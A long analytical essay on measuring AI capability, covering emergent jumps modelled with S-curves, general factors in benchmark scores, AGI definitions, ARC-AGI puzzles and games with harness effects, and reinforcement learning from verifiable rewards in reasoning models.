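Ruan and colleagues used the first three components to predict performance on other tests. Within a family of models, each component rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, but a given position on the components should mean the same performance in every family. Accuracy on a new test then follows an S-shaped curve,

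accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(−k(S − d))),

where S is a weighted sum of the components, d is the difficulty of the test, and k is the steepness of the curve. Any score between 0 and 100 per cent has to flatten at both ends. In between, it climbs from 10 to 90 per cent while S rises by only 4.4/k.

Suppose that S rises by 1 with every tenfold increase in compute, and that three tests each have a steepness of 4 and have respective difficulties of 2, 3 and 4.

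| S | Easy test (d = 2) | Medium test (d = 3) | Hard test (d = 4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 0% | 17% |
| 3 | 98% | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 98% | 50% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% |

S rises at a constant rate, but the score on each test stays near zero and then jumps, at a level of compute that differs from test to test. The average score rises more gradually.

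Ruan and colleagues tried this on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They fitted the curves to models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then predicted the scores of stronger models. For the arithmetic tasks, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute because too many of the weaker models could already do them. The predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute or model size. They published their formulas in May 2024, and the formulas still worked when they tested them that September on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters.

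This is unusually good evidence that a jump can be orderly. But the method predicts a model's score on one test from its scores on others, so the model must already exist. To forecast the score of a future model, a developer would have to extrapolate the relationship between compute and ability for that model family, with the same risks as forecasting from loss. Fitting the curves also requires some models that already score slightly above chance. The method estimates each test's difficulty and steepness from the data. It therefore shows how a steady rise in general ability can produce a jump in a test score, but doesn't explain why subtraction becomes possible at one level of ability and unscrambling words at another.

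### The Epoch Capabilities Index and FrontierMath

The research organisation Epoch AI applies a similar idea to current models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, using a separate S-curve for each benchmark with its own difficulty and steepness. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its earlier page, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, gives about 15 points a year since April 2024.

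Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, changed much faster. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent 14 months later. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the set in between. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), the update dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43.

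An S-curve can reconcile the two rates. At 14 to 15 points a year, the index gains about 17 points in 14 months. On a curve with a steepness of 0.4 per point, that gain raises the score from 5 to about 98 per cent, and the rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes about nine months. This is only an illustration, since an S-curve can pass through any two such scores.

These figures also don't isolate the effect of scale. The best models of 2025 and 2026 differ in how developers trained them, how long they reason before answering and which tools they can use. A steady rise over time could therefore come from a series of new methods, and the jump on FrontierMath is an emergent ability in Wei and colleagues' sense only if the models can be compared by scale.

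### Whether the factor only measures scale

A similar doubt applies to the general factor itself, which may measure little more than scale. The models in these studies learned from overlapping collections of internet text, most use the same kind of network, and compute is one of the main differences between them. Mixing old and new models makes the problem worse. Suppose ten old models score around 20 per cent on two tests and ten new ones score around 80 per cent. Even if the two scores are unrelated within each group, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, their correlation across all twenty models is about 0.97.

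Krakauer, one of the three researchers who defined emergence by internal reorganisation, checked how much of the factor came from such a trend. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to scores by release date and subtracted the predicted score from each model's actual score. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so models that scored above the trend on one benchmark still tended to do so on the others. However, release date is a poor substitute for scale because companies release large and small models at the same time. Comparing models trained with the same compute would be a stricter test.

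The number of parameters also explains only part of the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the two correlated at 0.54, which corresponds to about 29 per cent of the variation. Most of the gain came below 10 billion parameters. But the number of parameters leaves out the amount of training data, so compute, which reflects both, could explain considerably more.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor is getting weaker as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 per cent among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. He acknowledges that the second figure is based on only four models. Recent models also score close to the maximum on some of these benchmarks, which leaves little variation and can weaken correlations even without specialisation.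 The factor that accounts for 75 per cent of the variation across 156 models is also hard to reconcile with a rapid decline.

His other evidence is that seven of the ten correlations between tests turn negative once he removes the first component, and the average of all ten is −0.24. But the method itself produces almost exactly this average. The five tests had nearly equal weights, so each model's five remainders add up to about zero, and five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The individual correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated, at 0.59, and so were school mathematics and coding.

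### Correlations without a common cause

Even if the factor survived a comparison at equal compute, it might not correspond to any single ability. In the mutualism model that Han van der Maas and colleagues published in 2006, separate abilities help one another develop. Learning to read makes it easier to learn mathematics, for example, and the reverse. With two abilities that help each other equally, a person ends up with

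x₁ = K₁ + M·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + M·x₁,

where x₁ and x₂ are the levels of the abilities, K₁ and K₂ are the levels each would reach alone, and M is the strength of the help. Suppose that K₁ and K₂ vary equally between people and are unrelated. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ is then 2M/(1 + M²). With M = 0.25 it is 0.47, about the average for human tests, although nothing in the model corresponds to general intelligence.

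Godfrey Thomson offered another explanation for correlations between tests in 1916. If each test draws on many small, independent processes, two tests will correlate because they share some of them. Michaud and colleagues' quantization hypothesis implies even stronger correlations between neural networks' benchmark scores. If all networks learn the same skills in the same order, the number of skills a network has learned determines its score on every benchmark. One factor would then account for most of the differences between networks, but it would only be a count of unrelated skills.

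Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a summary of correlations, from psychological g, a cause of them. The studies of language models establish only psychometric g. Researchers calculate general ability from test scores, so it would be circular to say that the largest GPT-3 model can add because it has more general ability. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor represents intelligence or "achievement", meaning skill acquired from training on similar material.

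A factor also reflects only abilities on which models differ. If every model fails a test completely, the scores have no variance and can't correlate with anything. So the models could all lack something essential to human intelligence while their scores on other tests showed a perfect general factor.

### Scoring models against human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, avoid this problem by starting from a list of human abilities. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. They adapted ten domains from the CHC model and scored each out of 10, so a total of 100 per cent means AGI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that they left out six physical or sensory domains, including smell and touch.

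| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Progress was very uneven. Reasoning rose from 0 to 7, while long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what one has recently learned, stayed at 0. Because both models scored 0 on it, a factor analysis of the two would not have detected that ability. The table is also only weak evidence about which abilities come with scale, because OpenAI changed more than scale between the two models. The gains on sound, for instance, probably required training on sound.

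The total depends on the method of averaging. With an ordinary average, a model could reach 90 per cent without being able to store anything new in long-term memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that strength in one domain should not make up for failure in another, and replaces the ordinary average with a range of stricter ones, such as the geometric mean. On his combined measure, GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24 per cent. These figures use an earlier version of the scores, in which GPT-5's total was 58 per cent.

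The objection to averaging is reasonable, but the new numbers depend heavily on how zeros are handled. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati prevents this by replacing zeros with 0.000001. The geometric mean of GPT-5's scores in the table is then about 15 per cent, but it would be about 31 per cent if the replacement were 0.001, which is still practically zero.

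The averaging matters less when the question is simply whether a system is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the systems tested in 2025 do not qualify under this definition, because it requires parity across the whole profile. The paper acknowledges that the CHC model has a long independent history, but treats the choice of tests and weights for AI as discretionary.

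The list of domains used to test machines is also a choice. The CHC model records how abilities vary together among people, who all have much the same kind of brain. A language model's abilities may not divide in the same way, and Ilić and Gignac did not find the four separate abilities they looked for. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that a human list is appropriate because they aim to compare machines with people. In that case, their score measures how much of the human range a model covers, but it does not explain why the model has some abilities and lacks others.

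### Generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop trying to measure intelligence altogether. They separate three assumptions behind most tests of it:

- generality, that a system should do well on a wide range of tasks;
- stability, that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters;
- realism, that an underlying property called intelligence produces the performance.

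Dhar and colleagues argue that only generality is needed. They imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot on all three sports. The second assumes that handball and badminton are representative, and gets a robot that fails at polo. The third looks for an "athletic intelligence" that would produce skill at every sport, but no single set of qualities suits them all. As evidence, Dhar and colleagues show that models with higher scores on the ARC puzzles do not necessarily rank higher on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

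The robot example partly assumes its conclusion, because whether one set of qualities can serve many tasks is an empirical question. For existing benchmarks, the answer is largely yes. Ruan and colleagues predicted new scores from three numbers per model. These numbers have the same mathematical form as the hidden property that Dhar and colleagues reject, but they can be useful for prediction without being causes.

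Dhar and colleagues first define generality as a model's average performance over a distribution of tasks. Because an average can hide whether a model fails on easy or hard tasks, they add a measure based on a curve ψ(h), the model's success rate at difficulty h. They calculate its spread as

spread² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh,

where h̄ is the average difficulty weighted by success, and define generality as 1/spread. The intention is to reward a model that solves everything up to some difficulty and little beyond it. But the formula also penalises ability. A model that solves every task up to difficulty H has a spread of √(H³/12). Raising H from 1 to 10 therefore makes the model about 32 times less "general", although it can still do everything it could do before.

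The simpler definition doesn't have this defect, but someone still has to choose the distribution of tasks. If half the tasks are mathematics problems, a model that is good at mathematics will look more general than if only a tenth are. Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample, and accept that it will change as people find new uses for models. That makes their measure of generality easier to keep up to date than a fixed benchmark, but two researchers who disagree about which tasks matter will still disagree about which model is more general.

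## ARC puzzles and intelligence as efficient learning

General factors, profiles of human abilities and averages over tasks all measure how well a system performs. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that performance is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can improve it by adding data. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations from a video game, each with a suitable action, and uses the action stored with the situation most like the current one. With enough stored situations, the program could master the game, but they wouldn't help it play a different one.

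OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, is one of his real examples. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, yet within days of its public release, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. It could also use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Developers can also produce skill by building knowledge into a system, as IBM did for chess with Deep Blue.

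### Skill relative to knowledge and practice

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. In outline, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)].

The value of a task is a subjective weight for the importance of skill at that task. The other terms use Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence does. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task well enough, H(S) its length, and H(S | x) the length of the shortest program that produces S when given x as input.

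- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains, (H(S) − H(S | system)) / H(S).
- Experience is the relevant information in each step of practice that is still new to the system, added up and divided by H(S).
- Generalisation difficulty is H(S | system, P) / H(S), where P is the simplest program that handles all the practice cases. It is zero if P also handles the test.

Suppose a solution takes 1,000 bits, two systems each start with 400 of them, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. One system absorbs the other 600 bits the first time it sees them. The other needs so much repetition that it receives 1,600 bits of information it had not yet absorbed. With value and skill set to 1, the fast learner scores 0.5/(0.4 + 0.6) = 0.5 and the slow one 0.5/(0.4 + 1.6) = 0.25, although they end up equally skilled. A system that starts with the whole solution scores zero,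 because nothing is left for it to generalise.

As with universal intelligence, nobody can calculate the result exactly. Chollet offers the definition as a guide for building tests and says that other definitions may be equally valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of efficient learning.

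The definition conflicts with a simple version of the compression view. Suppose a learner has seen a point at −0.75 labelled "false" and one at 0.15 labelled "true". The short rule "true if x is above zero" fits both, but it fails if a new point at −0.1 turns out to be true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the nearest label gets it right. Chollet concludes that intelligence does not consist of finding the simplest rule for past data. But if the new point had been false, the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong. The objection also doesn't apply to Solomonoff's predictor, which keeps the longer rules but gives them less weight.

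### Puzzles that practice should not help with

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI-1) to put the definition into practice. In one of its puzzles, each example is a pair of coloured grids. The first grid has a red shape and a blue shape some distance apart, and in the second the red shape has moved towards the blue one until they touch. The test-taker sees a few such pairs without being told the rule, then gets a new first grid and has to construct the second, choosing its height, width and the colour of every square.

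Several features of the set make memorisation harder. Each of its 1,000 puzzles has its own rule, with 3.3 examples on average, and Chollet kept 200 puzzles private. People wrote most of the 1,000 by hand, so a developer can't recover a program that generated them all. The puzzles also don't depend on language or schooling. They require only ideas that Chollet takes to be close to innate in people, such as objects, contact, small numbers and symmetry.

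Chollet listed weaknesses from the start. The puzzles might overlap so much that a shortcut could solve them, he had no measure of how much generalisation each one required, and nobody had shown that the scores predict anything else.

### Larger models and o3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs competitions on the puzzles and tests commercial models. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o, a far stronger model, scored 5 per cent in 2024. This fits Chollet's claim that more pretraining mainly improves skill at familiar tasks. But the winner of a 2020 competition had already reached about 20 per cent by trying combinations of hand-written operations, a method few people would call intelligent. A high score was therefore never good evidence of efficient learning, even when language models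 scored poorly.

In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, did far better on 100 puzzles that outside developers had not seen.

| Answers generated per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

ARC Prize later recalculated these costs from the prices of a newer model. Paying a person to solve a puzzle cost about $5. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that o3 wrote about 43 million words per puzzle in the expensive setting, which he compared to the length of an encyclopaedia (quoted in Tom's Guide, *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*). The extra computation added only 12 of the 82 percentage points by which o3 beat GPT-4o, so o3 had most of its lead with just six answers per puzzle.

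Chollet argued that earlier models could only retrieve small programs memorised in training, while o3 could combine them into new ones by searching through chains of written reasoning, though he acknowledged that he was speculating about how o3 worked. He also wrote that its success proved that "architecture is everything". The comparison with earlier models does not show this, because OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

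All-or-nothing scoring may have made the jump look steeper. A grid of median height and width has 90 squares, and one wrong square makes the whole answer wrong. If errors were independent, raising the accuracy on each square from 97 to 99.7 per cent would raise the share of perfect grids from 6 to 76 per cent. This calculation overstates the effect, because a model that infers the wrong rule usually gets many squares wrong together. Partial-credit scores for both models would show how much of the jump remains.

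### ARC-AGI-2 and training on similar puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) kept the format but combined several rules in each puzzle. People take about 300 seconds on each one, compared with 30 on the older puzzles. The scores ARC Prize reported rose from 3.0 per cent for o3 in May 2025 to 92.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto also puts that model above 90 per cent on both sets of puzzles, at a negligible cost per task.

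The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent with a model of only 4 billion parameters, so size alone did not determine performance. Its developers, a team at Nvidia, trained it on synthetic puzzles and continued training it during the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the year's main advance as "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly uses feedback to improve a program or model.

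ARC Prize itself believes that the leading models owe part of their scores to training on puzzles like those in its tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its third test, describes how a developer can have a model invent puzzles like the public ones, solve them, check the answers automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. Millions of such puzzles might cover the possibilities so densely that a private puzzle would closely resemble one used in training.

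As evidence, the paper quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3, which called colour 3 green and colour 6 magenta. These are ARC's usual colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. The model had evidently learned from ARC data. It may not have trained on millions of imitations, though, because the public puzzles have been online since 2019 and it might have learned the colours from articles about them. The paper also reports that the latest models still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answer without reasoning first. So reading about the puzzles is not enough to solve them, though training on worked solutions might be.

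### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few possible actions, but has to discover what the actions do and how to win. ARC Prize tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished every level on their first attempt.

The score for a completed level is

(actions a typical person needed / actions the model needed)²,

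up to a cap. A model that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Unfinished levels count as zero, and later levels count for more. This is closer to Chollet's definition than a count of solved puzzles, because the number of actions measures how much experience a player needed with the game. But it leaves out whatever the model had learned before.

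| Model | Date of score | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

The rule matters most for the lowest scores. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a score of 0.25 per cent for Opus 4.6 at the benchmark's launch, when ARC Prize was comparing models with the second-best of ten players. After ARC Prize switched to a player near the median, it reported 0.50 per cent for the same model.

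Squaring probably doesn't explain the jump. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, writes in the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do. If so, most of the missing points came from levels that models never finished, which score zero with or without squaring.

OpenAI estimates from records of human play on the 25 public games that the average tester scored 48 per cent. So the statement that people can solve 100 per cent of the games doesn't mean that a typical person scores 100 per cent.

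### One model with two scores

A harness is the software that shows a model the game, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember between turns. A team at Duke University designed one for Opus 4.6 around three of the public games. In a variant of another game, the harness raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but in a different game the model scored 0 with or without it. The model could evidently perceive the grids and choose actions, but in the first case it lacked a strategy, which the harness supplied. For this reason, ARC Prize kept harnesses built for the games off its official leaderboard.

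ARC Prize's harness also affected the scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is room for about 43 frames of 4,096 squares at one character per square. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about one sixth as much.

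ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two setups and published both sets of results on the same day. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed to also keep the model's hidden reasoning and condense long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
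| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra reasoning effort helps mainly with the Standard harness and makes almost no difference with the adapter, so much of the reasoning under the Standard harness may go into reconstructing what the model had already worked out. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort beats Astra with the Standard harness and maximum effort by 34 points. The article also corrects TNW's earlier coverage, which compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 as if both came from the same test.

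Whether a model can finish certain levels therefore depends on the software around it as well as its weights. In Chollet's formal definition, an intelligent system includes an internal state and a rule for updating it, so a model that loses its reasoning after each move is a different system from one that keeps it. In this respect, the adapter gives a fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, and ARC Prize expects a future AGI to manage with it.

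Chollet made a similar distinction in July 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him ruling out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format, but accepting general settings that any customer can use. He added that testers should report the settings and the cost.

### Whether the models learn more efficiently

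The results support Chollet's narrower claim that more pretraining would not be enough. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely moved between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, then rose steeply once models reasoned before answering. Scale may still have mattered, since reasoning may work only in a model that has already learned a great deal. As with FrontierMath, the later scores don't isolate the effect of scale, because companies also changed the training data, the surrounding software and how they trained models to reason.

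The argument that the tests failed to isolate efficient learning is strongest for the two sets of static puzzles, and ARC Prize itself makes it about them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the more general worry that such a test measures aptitude for one class of puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 is harder to dismiss this way, because its designers deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, and a memorised answer is of little use in a game whose rules the player has to discover. A company could still train on thousands of invented games, and ARC Prize's report on Astra does not establish whether OpenAI did.

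There is also direct evidence of faster learning. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra finished 96 per cent of levels in fewer actions than the human baseline, and on average it needed 51.7 per cent fewer. ARC Prize says it had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games.

But the number of actions is only part of the denominator in Chollet's formula. The denominator also includes what the model learned in training, which counts as priors if the system is the trained model and as experience if the system is the training process. ARC-AGI-3 leaves this knowledge out on the assumption that nothing a model has read would give it an advantage over a person. That assumption is doubtful for a model that has read about many games and how to beat them. The size of the training set doesn't show how efficient a model is, because irrelevant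 knowledge adds almost nothing to the denominator. Astra learns a new game from fewer actions than most people need, but nobody knows whether it is more efficient than they are once its relevant prior knowledge is included.

It is less cost-efficient than the human testers. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds more than thousandfold differences in cost efficiency between AI systems of similar accuracy. Chollet's formula does not count computation, though he lists it as something a definition could add. Prices also change quickly. The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles that cost $26 each to run with o3 in 2024 cost very little by mid-2026.

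ARC Prize now describes Astra as "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim it is AGI, which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. Kamradt's report, which Chollet reviewed, points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. In the *ARC-AGI-3* paper a few months earlier, the foundation had also argued that models reason well only in fields they know enough about and where their answers could be checked automatically during training, whereas people's reasoning doesn't depend on knowing the field.

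The foundation is already considering tests of open-ended invention. In 2024 Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. A high score on any one test can't show that AGI has arrived by that standard, since someone may still create such a task. Nor can a high score prove that a system is intelligent by his definition, because a critic can always attribute the score to knowledge that the test didn't account for. To test the theory itself, researchers would need to train models on data they control and measure how much practice each one needs on tasks its training did not cover.

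## Reasoning trained by reinforcement

The models that did best on ARC's puzzles wrote out long reasoning before they answered. In 2022, only very large models seemed to benefit from doing this. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks a model for its intermediate steps, usually by putting worked examples in the prompt. Wei and colleagues counted a prompting technique as an emergent ability if it didn't improve results until models reached a certain size. On mathematical word problems, chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only from about 10²³ FLOP of training compute (68 billion parameters for LaMDA).

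Training a model to write out its steps worked at far smaller sizes. In an experiment in the same survey, LaMDA models learned from examples to write down intermediate results while adding eight-digit numbers. This helped models with as few as 40 million parameters, trained with 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute. Addition is easier than a word problem, but small models later learned harder reasoning too. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that was trained on 800,000 examples generated with a much larger reasoning model. The small model solved 28.9 per cent of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, compared with 9.3 per cent for GPT-4o.

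Comparing models by parameter count exaggerates the change, because small models now train on much more text. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 11 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek-AI trained its base model on 14.8 trillion. The addition experiment doesn't have this problem. The threshold reported in 2022 was specific to certain model families and to prompting, and training moved it, much as finetuning moved the threshold on exam questions.

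### Learning from checked answers

DeepSeek-AI obtained its reasoning model largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method needs problems whose answers a program can check, but no worked solutions. One round of GRPO, the version DeepSeek-AI used, goes as follows.

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, each with its reasoning. DeepSeek-AI used 16.
2. A program called a verifier checks them. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs tests. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0.
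3. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. The training program changes the weights so that the tokens of answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those of the others less probable. It limits how far the model can move.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem on 2 per cent of attempts will have at least one success in 28 per cent of groups of 16. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, only 0.16 per cent of groups will include a success. The method therefore relies on behaviour the model already produces occasionally. *Deep Reinforcement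 Learning* (2026) traces the approach to work such as STaR (2022), which finetuned models on their own successful reasoning.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The clearest case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI described in the same paper, later published in *Nature*. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek-AI skipped the usual stage of training on example solutions. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right and whether the model marked off its reasoning in the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, though its size did not change.

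The answers also grew longer, although the model was not rewarded for length. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as frequent. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. DeepSeek-AI took this as a sign that the model had learned to correct itself without being taught to.

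Part of the sudden change came from a higher limit on answer length. At step 8,200, DeepSeek-AI doubled the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The higher limit may also partly explain why the model, which hardly used the word "wait" early in training, used it much more after about step 8,000.

The base model had probably also read similar reasoning. DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that its pretraining data contained a large amount of mathematical reasoning and many answers written by OpenAI's models. As a check, it applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained version scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 per cent for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. Copying earlier reasoning models therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the model may have learned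 from text by people, who also write "wait" when they notice a mistake. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) describes a study by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) that found such "aha moments" in base models before any reinforcement learning.

The Qwen result also weakens the evidence for another apparent size threshold. When DeepSeek-AI first tried the method on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, their answers became longer and more repetitive, and their AIME scores did not improve. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve, so DeepSeek-AI concluded that the method needs a sufficiently large model. But Qwen2-Math-7B is no larger than the models that failed. What the base model had already learned, presumably more mathematics in this case, must matter as well as its size.

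### What base models can do with many attempts

A starting score of 15.6 per cent means that the base model could already solve some of the problems some of the time. Researchers measure this kind of partial ability with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

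With p = 2 per cent, the chance is 18 per cent over 10 attempts and 87 per cent over 100.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

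Suppose, for example, that the base model can solve 80 per cent of the problems, each on 5 per cent of attempts, while the trained model can solve only 60 per cent, but each on 90 per cent of attempts.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 54% |
| 10 | 32% | 60% |
| 100 | 80% | 60% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model's existing solutions easier to reach but does not create new ones. Base models solved nearly every problem that their trained versions solved. During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 fell. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although this test covered only two problems. By contrast, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed ahead of its base model however many attempts each had.

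With so many attempts, a model may reach some correct answers by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 23 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts and 64 per cent within 1,024. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for some of the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, but six problems are too few to conclude much. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, and those results are more convincing because a program will almost never pass a full set of tests by luck.

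Other researchers dispute this conclusion. Wen and colleagues (2025) checked the reasoning as well as the answer and, according to Krishnamurthy and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), however, cites the same study to support the view that training only amplifies abilities the model already has. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also cite *ProRL* (2025), a study of longer training in which new abilities seemed to appear after continued practice on hard problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims gains beyond the base model. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result.

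### What the trained model does differently

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested which tokens account for the improvement from reinforcement learning. They ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and its trained version together on 120 AIME problems. Wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, the researchers used the trained model's choice, and the base model wrote the rest of the answer. The trained model's tokens made up about 4 per cent of the text and produced 90.5 per cent of the gain in first-attempt accuracy.

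| Who writes the answer | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
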